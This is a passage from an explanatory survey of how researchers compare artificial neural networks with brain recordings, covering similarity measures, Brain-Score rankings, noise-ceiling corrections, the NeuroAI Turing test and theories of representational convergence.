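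Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, argue that differences ignored by measures such as CKA can matter. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, and so do many units in the first layer of AlexNet. When Khosla and Williams rotated that layer's weights at random, the edge detectors almost disappeared, yet the two versions are equivalent under CKA.

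A stricter rule gives every unit a partner. One-to-one matching pairs each unit in one system with a different unit in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average correlation between partners as high as possible. It works only if the systems have equally many units. Soft matching removes this restriction by letting units share partners:

score = the largest possible value of Σ*P*ᵢⱼ*r*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

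Here *x*ᵢ is the list of unit *i*'s responses to all the stimuli, *y*ⱼ is neuron *j*'s list, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the match between them. With *N* units and *M* neurons, each unit's matches must add up to 1/*N* and each neuron's to 1/*M*. If there are two units and four neurons, each unit's matches add up to a half and each neuron's to a quarter, so in the simplest solution each unit is matched with two neurons.

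Soft matching gives each unit in a network an equal share of the matching, which keeps a large network from scoring as highly similar to every smaller one. Khosla and Williams imagine two networks, X and Y, with three units each, all uncorrelated with one another, and a third network, Z, that contains copies of all six. If each unit were simply paired with its best match, X and Y would both match Z perfectly, despite having nothing in common with each other. Under soft matching, X and Z score only 0.5, because half of Z's units have no good match in X.

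To test whether units' preferences are arbitrary, Khosla and Williams took pairs of image-recognition networks that had started from different random weights and gradually rotated the activations of one of them. The soft-matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased, even when the two networks had different designs or had trained on different pictures. Separate networks therefore develop units with somewhat similar preferences. A likely reason is that a network applies its nonlinear rule to each unit separately, so a unit can't be swapped for an arbitrary mixture of units.

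### Why permissive rules make systems look alike

Each rule disregards certain changes to a network.

| Rule | Changes that leave the network's score the same |
|---|---|
| One-to-one and soft matching | Listing the units in another order; turning any single unit up or down |
| RSA (with distances) and CKA | Listing the units in another order; rotating the activations; turning the whole layer up or down |
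| Linear predictivity | Any reversible mixing of units by weighted sums |

The last row is exactly true only when there is no penalty on large weights. Rotations and changes of order are themselves weighted sums, so linear predictivity is unaffected by any change that leaves the other rules unaffected, and by some other changes too.

Suppose 99 units of a network track the brightness of different parts of a picture and one unit responds to animals. Linear predictivity can put nearly all the weight on that one unit and predict an animal-preferring neuron almost perfectly. RSA counts all 100 units equally, so the network's dissimilarities mostly reflect brightness, and the network scores badly against a brain area that groups pictures by animal. Linear predictivity is therefore the better measure of whether the network contains the information, while RSA is better for testing whether it organises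 pictures as the brain does.

A very permissive measure can fail to tell networks apart. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that disregards all reversible mixing of units gives the same score to every network with at least as many independent units as there are stimuli. Such a network can reproduce any list of responses to those stimuli, as the four-unit network did for the cat, dog, car and bus. Testing on new stimuli reveals some differences, but networks can still score alike. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks of different designs with human IT, using RSA but reweighting each network's features to fit the brain data. Fitting improved the match by 124 per cent, and all nine then did well. Avitan and Golan also found that networks' scores became more alike when they fitted the networks to human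 judgements. Höfling and colleagues found that, for most brain areas, several quite different networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

Khosla and Williams proposed soft matching as a remedy. They compared four networks trained to recognise objects with fMRI recordings of people looking at 1,000 photographs. Two were convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual system. One was a transformer, a design first developed for language, and one was a hybrid. Linear predictivity ranked the networks in much the same order in all three of the brain's higher visual streams. On soft matching, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers as models of the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, and all four networks fitted that stream better than the other two streams.

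Khosla and Williams count this in soft matching's favour because it agrees with what researchers already believed about these networks and streams. A measure that separates models more clearly is better only if the separation is correct, and agreement with those beliefs is weak evidence of that, because the experiment was supposed to test them.

### Brain-Score

Martin Schrimpf and his colleagues at MIT built Brain-Score, a platform that scores each network on many tests. They introduced it in the 2018 paper *Brain-Score*, along with a public website that ranks the networks researchers submit. In *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence* (2020), Schrimpf and colleagues argued that the field would progress faster if models had to account for many experiments together, and that no single laboratory could organise this. They treat each network as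 a hypothesis about the brain that new recordings can refute.

Each Brain-Score test consists of a dataset and a scoring rule. The neural tests for vision cover V1, V2, V4 and IT, four stages of the object-recognition pathway. Many of them use linear regression, as Yamins and colleagues did. The behavioural tests include error consistency. A network's overall vision score is the average of its neural and behavioural scores.

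MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page says that the platform has dozens of experimental datasets and that version 2.0 added the brain's language areas, so researchers can now score language models as well. BERG's *brainscore vision*, a guide to software that draws on the platform, says that hundreds of vision models are available. Anyone can run the public tests on their own computer, but a full score requires submitting the model to the website. MIT Quest's list of recent research using the platform includes criticism of it. An August 2026 paper by Dujmović and colleagues argues that networks that do well on a Brain-Score test of how people group parts into wholes do not process them in a humanlike way.

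A model's average score can hide large differences between its scores on individual measures. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) analysed 80 vision models with complete results on 69 measures. The average correlation between two measures was 0.198, and some pairs correlated negatively, so a model near the top on one measure could be near the bottom on another. The two models with the highest overall scores ranked 71st and 75th on the neural tests.

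These two models came first because behavioural scores varied more than neural ones and reached higher values, about 0.6 against 0.5. Suppose one network scores 0.5 on the neural tests and 0.3 on the behavioural ones, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. The first matches the brain much better by this standard, but the second has the higher overall score, 0.5 against 0.4. Ahlert and colleagues calculated that behavioural scores alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in overall scores, and neural scores for only 33 per cent, so the platform's 2024 rankings of vision models mostly reflected their behaviour.

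Ahlert and colleagues tried other ways of combining the same results. Putting all the measures on a common scale before averaging barely changed the ranking of models, which correlated at 0.92 with the original. Averaging each model's rank on every measure changed it much more, and the correlation fell to 0.47. That is weak for two summaries of the same data, although Ahlert and colleagues call the changes arguably not dramatic. Someone choosing the "most brain-like" network would often pick a different one depending on how the results were combined.

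### Same networks, different rankings

A low correlation between networks' scores on a test of V1 and on a test of human errors need not be a problem, because a network can resemble people in one respect and not the other. Disagreement is more troubling between two measures that should answer the same question about the same brain area. Höfling and colleagues cite Soni and colleagues (2024) and Ahlert and colleagues for the finding that different measures rank models inconsistently, and they complain that researchers often don't justify their choice of measure. The inconsistency also affects general conclusions about which networks are brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* contrasts the Brain-Score finding that more accurate networks tend to be more brain-like, at least up to a point, with an RSA study that found more complex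 networks to be less brain-like.

Measures sometimes agree. In Höfling and colleagues' comparison, V-JEPA 2, a family of networks that learns by predicting missing parts of videos, scored highest overall on both RSA and linear predictivity. A result that holds under both measures is more convincing than one that holds under only one, and Williams recommends that neuroscientists report several. When the measures conflict, however, researchers still have to decide which one to trust.

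### Choosing the rule by comparing animals

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose choosing a rule for comparing networks with brains by testing it on animals of the same species, whose brains should match. A rule too strict to match one mouse's primary visual cortex with another's is too strict for judging a network, even if it separates models well. One-to-one matching of neurons looks doubtful on these grounds, since the number of neurons in the human neocortex can differ between people by up to a factor of two. They therefore look for the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They call this set the inter-animal transform class and use it to compare networks with brains.

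The rule should also keep different brain areas apart. For the responses of one area in one animal, let *a* be the average dissimilarity to the same area in other animals and *b* the average dissimilarity to other areas. Thobani and colleagues measure specificity as

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

Suppose a moderate rule gives *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, so that *s* is 0.67. Under a very strict rule, everything might count as dissimilar, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.8, and *s* falls to 0.13. Under a very permissive rule, everything might count as similar, with *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.3, and *s* is 0.5. Strictness alone therefore does not make a rule good at telling areas apart, because the rule must also score the same area in different animals as similar.

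Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of AlexNet trained from different random starting points. Ridge regression predicted one copy's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because of the nonlinear rule that turns each unit's total into its activation. The copies' totals were close to weighted sums of one another, but their activations were less so. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the rule in the first copy, fitted a weighted sum to predict the second copy's totals, and applied the rule again. This predicted the second copy's activations almost as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples, and it had higher specificity than that network, ridge regression or soft matching.

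Results from real recordings were similar. In 31 mice shown 118 stimuli, soft matching was the worst at predicting one animal's neurons from the others', ridge regression was much better, and an approximate version of the new method was better still. In human fMRI responses to 1,000 photographs, ridge regression did best on both prediction and specificity, and soft matching again did worst. The new method had no advantage in the human data, perhaps because each voxel averages over so many neurons that the effect of the nonlinear rule disappears.

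Thobani and colleagues argue that if researchers can predict either of two brains from the other, they should also compare a network with a brain in both directions. The network with 99 brightness units would then score poorly, because researchers could not predict those units from an area that responds only to animals. The method helped with a dispute about networks whose training encourages neighbouring units to respond alike, as neighbouring patches of cortex do. Predicting the brain from the networks had failed to distinguish these from ordinary networks. Predicting the networks from the brain separated the two kinds clearly and favoured two of the networks trained this way, in agreement with soft matching. Regression in both directions also separated Khosla and Williams's four networks more strongly than soft matching had.

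This weakens the case for soft matching as a way to distinguish models, but not the evidence that single units have preferences worth explaining. Thobani and colleagues suggest that the best rule may lie between the two, allowing some mixing of units but not any mixture at all. They searched only a handful of existing rules, so a stricter one that maps animals just as well may exist. Predicting a network from a brain can also mislead, because an experimenter records every unit of the network but often only a small sample of the neurons. A unit that looks unpredictable may have its counterpart among the unrecorded neurons.

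Researchers favour different evidence for choosing among similarity measures. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) proposes that a good measure should find large differences between systems that behave differently. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues examined how well measures reflect the anatomy of the cortex. They found that the ones that compare activity directly, rather than through tables of dissimilarities, gave the most consistent results across people.

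## The NeuroAI Turing test: differing from a brain no more than another brain does

A researcher who has chosen a similarity measure still needs to know what score is good enough. Ranking networks against one another, as Brain-Score does, shows which one fits the recordings best but not whether any of them fits well. Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing test to set a passing score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) treats the test as a clear statement of the goal of NeuroAI, the field that uses artificial networks to model brains.

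### What a model has to do to pass

Researchers start with the responses of several organisms, animals or people, to the same conditions, such as a set of photographs. Call organism *i*'s responses *X*ᵢ and the model's responses *X*ₘ. The researchers choose a measure, *M*, that turns any two sets of responses into one number. Feather and colleagues treat this number as a distance, so a smaller one means a closer match. They define two sets of distances:

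Δ(organism) = {*M*(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) for all organisms *i* ≠ *j*}

Δ(model) = {*M*(*X*ₘ, *X*ᵢ) for all organisms *i*}

With three monkeys, A, B and C, the first set contains the distances A–B, A–C and B–C, and the second contains the model's distances to A, B and C.

Next the researchers choose a significance level, α, and a two-sample test that assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. One option is the rank-sum test, which puts all the distances in order and checks whether those from one set crowd towards one end. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The model passes if it meets two conditions:

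1. The test fails to reject the null hypothesis, meaning that *p* ≥ α.
2. A statistic of the researchers' choice, such as the difference in means or medians, indicates that the model's distances are not systematically larger than the distances between organisms, or otherwise different from them.

The responses can be behaviour as well as neural activity. Feather and colleagues require a model of a whole organism to pass on both, because a difference in behaviour means something inside differs too. They drop the behavioural requirement for a model of a single brain area, such as IT, because an animal's choices also depend on the rest of its brain.

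### Why the yardstick is another brain

In the podcast interview *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Nayebi, who proposed the test with three other researchers, explains why a perfect score is the wrong target. A neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same photograph. Researchers already allow for this with a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how noisy the recordings are. But two monkeys' brains would respond somewhat differently even if neurons were perfectly consistent. A model that falls short of the noise ceiling might therefore be a bad model, or it might differ from this monkey only as much as other monkeys do. Nayebi wants models to be "as good as brains are to each other" on whatever measure the researcher chooses.

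A different standard changed Nayebi's view of HvM, a much-used set of recordings from macaque visual cortex. Around 2016 and 2017, models seemed to explain only 50 or 60 per cent of what the noise ceiling allowed, which suggested that the field needed large advances. When Nayebi and his colleagues measured the models against how well one monkey's neurons predict another's, the models reached about 90 per cent of that standard. He concludes that researchers should collect harder data instead of trying to raise scores on HvM. He does not claim that anyone has solved object recognition, since the monkeys only looked at pictures and the data cover a fraction of a second after each one appeared.

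Another brain is a sensible standard for a model of what members of a species have in common, but it is less suitable for a model of one particular person. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a brain–computer interface, a device that reads a patient's neural activity, may ultimately have to match that patient more closely than other people's brains do.

### Correcting for noise

Raw scores are too low because noise weakens every correlation. Let *t* be a neuron's true responses to a set of pictures, *s* the recorded responses, and *p* a model's predictions. If the noise is independent of everything else, it makes *s* more variable without changing how *s* and *p* vary together. The correlation therefore shrinks by a fixed factor:

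Corr(*p*, *s*) = Corr(*p*, *t*) × Corr(*t*, *s*)

Nobody can observe *t*, but the researcher can show each picture many times, split the showings into two halves and average each half. The two averages, *s*₁ and *s*₂, share the true responses and have separate noise. Noise weakens their correlation twice, once for each half, so

Corr(*s*₁, *s*₂) = Corr(*t*, *s*₁)²

This correlation is called the reliability. Suppose the true responses have a variance of 64 and the noise a variance of 36. The reliability is 64/100 = 0.64, and even a perfect model's correlation with the recording could reach only √0.64 = 0.8.

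The predictions are noisy too, because the researcher fits them to noisy recordings. She can fit them twice, once on each half of the data, and correlate the two sets of predictions to get their reliability. Dividing by both shrinkage factors gives

corrected score = raw correlation / √(reliability of predictions × reliability of neuron)

If the raw correlation is 0.45 and the reliabilities are 0.81 and 0.64, the corrected score is 0.45/√(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.45/0.72 = 0.625.

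Suppose another animal's brain gets a corrected score of 0.66. The model has then reached 0.625/0.66, or 95 per cent, of brain–brain similarity. To find the share of variance the model explains, researchers square both the correlation and the ceiling, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) does for fMRI recordings. The model explains 0.625², or 39 per cent, of the explainable variance, while the other brain explains 44 per cent. The 95 and 39 per cent figures are both correct, but a paper that reports only one of them can make the work look almost finished or barely begun.

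Correcting for noise in the predictions matters because a network's activations are exact, while recordings from another animal are noisy. Without the correction, a model could outscore a brain merely because of this difference. Suppose the other animal's raw score was 0.40 and its predictions had a reliability of 0.57. Before correction, the model is ahead, 0.45 to 0.40. After correction, the animal is ahead, 0.66 to 0.625, since 0.40/√(0.57 × 0.64) is about 0.66.

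Each half contains only half the showings, so it is less reliable than the full data. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full data as 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between halves. A correlation of 0.47 becomes 0.64. Feather and colleagues adjust the reliabilities this way but still calculate the numerator from half the showings, so their formula corrects too little. The shortfall is greatest where reliability is lowest, which tends to favour the model because another animal's predictions are usually less reliable than a network's.

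The derivation also depends on assumptions about the noise. Feather and colleagues justify it for strong correlations and note that their approximations hold for Gaussian noise but may fail for other kinds. For example, slow drifts that affect both halves alike would look like signal and make the recordings seem more reliable than they are.

Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, compared the common ways of estimating noise ceilings, using three sets of human recordings and simulations in which they knew the true ceiling. Most methods worked reasonably well when one person saw the same stimuli repeatedly under constant conditions. When researchers treated recordings from different people as repeats of the same measurement, the methods generally set the ceiling too low, because they counted real differences between people as noise. Dividing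 a model's score by a ceiling that is too low overstates how well the model matches the brain.

Maier and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range when only a lower bound on the ceiling is available. If 0.72 were such a bound in the example above, the range would run from the raw 0.45 to the corrected 0.625. They also cite van Bree and colleagues, who found that researchers often mistake the reliability for the highest possible correlation. With a reliability of 0.64, this mistake would make a model that correlates at 0.64 look perfect, although the real limit is 0.8.

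The same correction works for behaviour. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies it to people's ratings of how authentic images look. It estimates the ratings' reliability by splitting them in half, and the networks' reliability by comparing ten separately trained copies.

### Passing with three animals

The first condition counts a failure to find a difference as success, so a model can pass because there is too little data, as it can in a test of conversation with too few judges. With three monkeys and a symmetric measure, such as RSA, there are three distances between monkeys and three between the model and each monkey. If the null hypothesis is true and the scores are independent, the model's three distances are equally likely to occupy any three of the six places in the ranking. Of the 20 possible arrangements, the two most extreme put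 the model's distances in the top three or bottom three places, so the smallest possible two-sided *p* is 2/20, or 0.10.

With α at the usual 0.05, no model can fail the first condition, not even one that responds at random. A one-sided test does not help, because its smallest *p* is exactly 0.05 and the definition counts *p* = α as a pass. The result then depends on the second condition, which sets no limit on how large a difference in means or medians a researcher may disregard.

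Linear predictivity depends on which brain is used to predict the other, so three monkeys yield six brain–brain scores. This lowers the smallest possible *p* to 2/84, about 0.02, so a model can now fail the test. But the rank test treats the six scores as independent, although they come from just three monkeys.

Scores that share an animal are not independent. If monkey A's electrodes worked badly, both the A–B and A–C scores suffer. With more subjects, this can make the test too strict. Ten people give 45 pairs, but their scores are not 45 independent pieces of evidence. If an eleventh person has a slightly unusual brain, all ten of his scores against the others will be a little low. The test may treat these as ten separate signs that he is different and wrongly reject him.

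Höfling and colleagues allowed for this in their study of people watching videos. They compared 50 pairs drawn from ten people but calculated the uncertainty as though they had ten scores, which makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large.

A cleaner method would treat the model as one more individual and rank all the individuals by their average distance to the others. If the model is like another brain, it is equally likely to take any rank. Its chance of having the largest average distance would be 1 in 4 with three monkeys and would fall to 1 in 20 only with 19. Few laboratories record from that many monkeys, though studies of mice and people can include enough subjects.

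Recording more animals helps, but it also makes tiny differences statistically significant, so under the present definition the same model can pass with few animals and fail with more. An equivalence test, which also guards against small samples in conversation experiments, avoids this problem. For example, if the researcher treats gaps below 0.05 as too small to matter, a model that scores 0.625 against another brain's 0.66 can pass even when the gap of 0.035 is statistically significant.

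In a small study with a standard error of 0.02, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about −0.005 to 0.075. The difference test passes the model because the interval includes zero, although the true gap could easily be more than 0.05. In a large study with a standard error of 0.005, the interval runs from 0.025 to 0.045. The difference test fails the model, even though this study gives much better evidence that the model is close to a brain. An equivalence test passes the model because the whole interval lies below 0.05.

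Feather and colleagues describe α as a flexible threshold, but changing it doesn't set how large a gap between model and brain is acceptable. In most research, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 makes a claim harder to establish. In this test it makes passing easier, because researchers then need stronger evidence to declare the model different. Researchers have to judge what gap is acceptable, and the spread of scores among real animals is a natural starting point.

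### Where the models stand

Feather and colleagues collected earlier results and compared the best models with brain–brain similarity in each area.

| Brain area | Best models compared with another brain |
|---|---|
| Macaque IT, which supports object recognition | About 90% |
| Human visual cortex, measured with fMRI | About 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex | Nearly 90% |
| Rodent medial entorhinal cortex, which helps track location | Close |
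| Primate dorsomedial frontal cortex | Far below |
| Human auditory cortex | Clearly below |
| Human language areas | Below |

The definition sets no percentage, so reaching 90 per cent does not by itself mean a model passes. Feather and colleagues say more cautiously that models have "reasonably saturated" the macaque data and that researchers should move on to other benchmarks. They also say that no model passes the complete test for a whole brain, because models still behave differently from people and animals, especially when predicting how a moving scene will unfold.

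The results for vision have since improved on at least one measure. In Höfling and colleagues' comparison, the best networks matched or exceeded brain–brain similarity in almost every visual area under linear predictivity, but showed no similar sign of having reached that limit under RSA. The same networks can therefore pass the test on one measure and fail it on another, even when compared with the same ten people. A claim that a model passes the NeuroAI Turing test is incomplete unless it names the measure and the recordings.

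### Two claims of a pass

Nayebi co-authored two later papers that claim their models pass the test, and they show how much the result depends on the data. In *Task-Optimized Convolutional Recurrent Networks Align with Tactile Processing in the Rodent Brain*, Chung, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise objects from the forces on a simulated mouse's whiskers. They compared the networks with recordings from the whisker area of the cortex in 11 mice. The best networks matched the recordings more closely than the mice matched one another on average, and the researchers concluded that the networks had passed the test "robustly".

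The mice had encountered only six stimuli: a concave and a convex object, each at three distances. Six stimuli make 15 pairs, so RSA reduced each brain to 15 numbers. The average similarity between one mouse and the others was 0.175, with a standard error of 0.161. An approximate 95 per cent interval runs from below zero to about 0.5, so the data are only weak evidence that mouse brains resemble one another at all. The highest corrected score was 1.34, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Corrected scores can exceed 1 when the reliabilities they are divided by are small and uncertain.

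Beating an average of 0.175 under these conditions is weak evidence that a network resembles a mouse's brain. Chung and colleagues also scored each network by the layer that best matched the recordings, which tends to raise the score when the data are noisy. They acknowledge that the small range of stimuli may explain the low similarity between mice, and they call for recordings with more stimuli and more animals.

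Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, had to meet a much harder standard. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so experimenters can image almost the whole brain at once, including about 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes, a kind of non-neuronal cell. When experimenters hold a fish's head still and its attempts to swim have no visible effect, it struggles, gives up for a while and then tries again. The similarity between fish in brain activity during these switches was nearly 100 per cent.

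The researchers built a simulated fish with a body and a network to control it. It first learned how its surroundings normally respond when it swims. They then fixed its head in place and rewarded it according to how the mismatch between its old and new expectations compared with its recent average. The simulated fish developed a stable cycle of swimming and resting. Simulated fish trained with other kinds of reward did not.

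Keller and colleagues paired each recorded cell with the one artificial unit whose activity correlated with it most strongly, so they could not create a match by mixing many units. The network captured nearly all the explainable variance in the cells and also best matched the real fish's swimming around each switch. Simpler alternatives, such as the average response of the cells and an engineering controller, did worse. This is a more convincing pass than the whisker result, and it covers behaviour as well as neural activity.

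But it concerns one kind of event, a fish giving up. Even across 260,000 cells, activity during that event may take only a few basic forms, such as rising, falling or building up slowly, and a network that produces those forms can have units that match most of the cells. Keller and colleagues also modelled the reward on what earlier experiments had shown about how zebrafish decide to stop. They list the narrow range of behaviour among the study's limitations.

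### Too lenient, too strict, too easy to game

Feather and colleagues anticipate the objection that poor data make the test too easy. With few neurons or noisy recordings, one animal's brain predicts another's badly, and mediocre models reach the same low score. They reply that this is a fault of the dataset, which researchers can detect by recalculating brain–brain similarity with more and more neurons, stimuli or repetitions. If the similarity keeps rising, the dataset is too small to set a fair standard. If it levels off, the remaining differences probably reflect real variation between animals.

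In mouse visual cortex, similarity approached 1 faster with Neuropixels (thin probes that record spikes from many neurons) than with calcium imaging, which suggests the probes give better data for this purpose. Nayebi says similar calculations for HvM showed brain–brain similarity starting to level off. This is a good reply, provided researchers do the calculation before announcing that a model has passed.

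Others might call the test impossibly strict, since no model comes close in some areas. Feather and colleagues answer that models have nearly reached the standard in several visual areas and that the remaining gaps show where to work next. The test is harder to apply to higher cognition, because people may solve the same problem by different strategies. For such cases they recommend measures that capture what individuals share. Researchers who study navigation, for example, average a cell's activity at each location in an enclosure, so they can compare animals that took different routes.

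A more serious worry is that researchers could game the test. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Feather and colleagues reply that their test has no single measure to target, and that researchers have not managed to raise scores with simple tricks. Scores on common measures have often levelled off or fallen, and the largest gains came from real advances in AI, such as deeper networks and better ways of learning without labels.

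The freedom to choose a measure could make the test too easy to pass. Middlebrooks told Nayebi, "It almost sounds like I can pass it if I want to." Nayebi conceded that somebody could pass by choosing a trivial measure, such as one that gives zero for every comparison. He left it to scientists to judge whether a measure suits the question, and said that a complete theory of the brain should pass many such tests.

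Researchers can also game the test more subtly, without an absurd measure, by trying several respectable measures, layers and summary statistics and reporting the combination that passes. Feather and colleagues remove some of this freedom by recommending the strictest measure that suits the question. They follow Thobani and colleagues, who derive the rule for comparing a model with a brain from comparisons between animals. Choosing everything else before looking at the model's scores would remove most of the remaining freedom.

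### Models that beat the brains

A model can score higher on similarity to a brain than another brain does. Feather and colleagues suggest that this sometimes happens because the model resembles an average brain. They compare the effect to the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many guesses is more accurate than most individual guesses.

Suppose each person's responses combine a part that everyone shares with a personal part that is equally variable in everyone, and the shared part accounts for 66 per cent of each person's variance. Two people's responses then correlate at 0.66. A model that reproduced the shared part perfectly and had no personal part would correlate with each person at √0.66, or about 0.81. It would match people better than they typically match one another, without being unrealistically good.

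Brain–brain similarity is therefore a pass mark that a model can exceed, and its value depends on the reference chosen. Höfling and colleagues calculated one estimate from pairs of people and a higher one by predicting each person from the average of the other nine. In this example, the first would be 0.66 and the second about 0.79, so a model that scored 0.70 would exceed the first but fall well short of the second.

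The ideal average model could fail the test if the definition is taken literally, because its distances to people would be smaller than the distances between people, and a two-sided test with enough data would detect the difference. Feather and colleagues summarise their standard as differing "no more" than brains do, and Chung and colleagues counted a higher score as a pass, so a one-sided test fits the purpose better.

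The opposite case, in which a model passes despite missing something that every brain has, is more troubling. A model that scores exactly 0.66 in the example passes, yet it may capture only two-thirds of the variance in what everyone shares. Another person's brain does no better by this calculation, but its errors vary from one individual to the next, and the measured distance is the same in both cases. For models that are supposed to account for variability, Feather and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which researchers would train several copies from different random starting points and require them to vary as much as animals do. Copies that all left out the same third would probably resemble one another too closely and fail.

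## Do systems that behave better also become more like the brain?

In principle, two systems can behave identically but work differently inside, because one of them can recode its internal activity and undo the recoding before it answers. But in practice there may be few ways to recognise objects or follow a story as well as people do, and all of them may resemble the brain's. A scientist could then infer a system's internal processes from its performance, so testing its behaviour would also test its similarity to the brain. Researchers put forward two arguments for this view in 2024.

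### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many rules can separate daytime photographs from night-time ones, such as measuring the average brightness or the colour of the sky. Far fewer can name a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light. If evolution found one of those few solutions and training an artificial network finds another, the brain and the network will probably be alike.

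The principle applies to systems of a given size. Block's lookup table does a very hard task by a crude method, which only its enormous size makes possible.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Aran Nayebi turn the principle into theorems about artificial networks. They distinguish weak alignment, in which one network's totals at a layer (its units' values before the nonlinear rule) are weighted sums of the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match. They first prove that weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, provided the task makes real use of the units.

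Suppose one network has two units with totals *u* and *v*, and another has two units with totals *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. Each network's totals are weighted sums of the other's, so the networks are weakly aligned. Both networks then turn negative totals into zero. The first network's outputs bend where *u* or *v* crosses zero, and the second's bend where *u* + *v* or *u* − *v* does. No weighted sum of the second network's outputs bends in the same places as the first's, so if both units matter to the next layer, the next layers cannot match. If the next layers do match, then the units must have matched already.

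A task's difficulty can be measured as the smallest number of units a layer must use to do it. If a task needs 3,000 of a layer's 4,096 units, at least 73 per cent of that layer's units must have partners in any network that is weakly aligned with its network at both layers.

The second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, is that if two networks without redundant units match at a late layer, the match spreads back through the earlier layers, except for combinations of weights so special that a random choice would never produce them. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and real brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, and that the choice of similarity measure matters little.

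Applying the theorems to brains is more open to dispute than the theorems themselves. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution removes redundant neurons because they waste energy, but acknowledge that nobody has established this. Training might also favour the special combinations of weights, although they see no reason why it should. Two real systems also never match exactly at the output, and under the approximate version of the theorem the mismatch can grow with each step back. If it can double at every layer, a mismatch of 0.05 at the output could be as large as 0.4 three layers earlier. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the real growth rates.

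Another objection is that brains and machines work under different constraints. A brain has to run on little energy and fit its wiring inside a skull, and it learns from one animal's continuous, moving experience, while most vision networks learn from huge collections of still photographs. The brain's constraints could rule out solutions that a machine could use, or make a different solution best. Feather, Nayebi and colleagues cite work in which adding biological constraints to a network's design or training made it more brain-like.

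Other evidence suggests that the choice of measure does matter. Höfling and colleagues measured how similar each visual area in one person's brain was to every area in another's, giving each area a characteristic pattern of similarities. These patterns were very stable across people. A network layer that resembles area V4 should reproduce V4's pattern, but even top-ranked networks often failed to do so, and networks that had tied on the standard score differed sharply in how well they did.

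Yamins and Nayebi can explain some disagreements between measures. If a network contains fifty copies of one unit, RSA counts that unit fifty times, while a fitted weighted sum can ignore the copies. They propose removing such redundancy before applying RSA. This may reconcile some measures, but researchers would have to show this for real recordings.

### One world, one representation

Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when they do different tasks or when one learns from pictures and another from text. They argued that this happens because pictures and text are both products of the same world, and large networks increasingly capture its underlying structure. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

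One way to test this is to give a vision network a thousand photographs and a language network their captions. For each photograph, the researcher lists the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly, then does the same for each caption in the language network. The score is the average share of a photograph's list that matches its caption's list. Two unrelated networks would score about 1 per cent.

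Other measures, such as CKA, can give unrelated networks much higher scores if the networks have many more units than there are stimuli. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this makes wide networks look alike. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

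To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled how items in one network were paired with items in the other, recalculated the best score, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold that scores from shuffled data seldom exceed. Raw scores below the threshold become zero, and higher scores are rescaled to run from 0 at the threshold to 1 for a perfect score. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

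After this correction, most of the convergence found with CKA and similar measures disappeared. Networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items differed. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

The question is still open. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for choosing the best layer can itself make the wider convergence disappear. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the disputed measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbour lists record which items are close, whereas CKA also depends on how close they are, so two networks could agree on the first and disagree on the second at any scale.

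None of these comparisons between networks involves a brain, and networks could become more alike while remaining unlike us, as Geirhos and colleagues found for errors in recognising pictures. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that if brains share the representation that networks are approaching, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains, so larger and more capable networks should predict brain activity better.

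### Vision networks since 2014

In the years after Yamins and colleagues' 2014 study, networks that recognised objects better generally also predicted neural responses in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex better. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recall that a network trained only to recognise objects matched these responses better than one trained directly to predict them.

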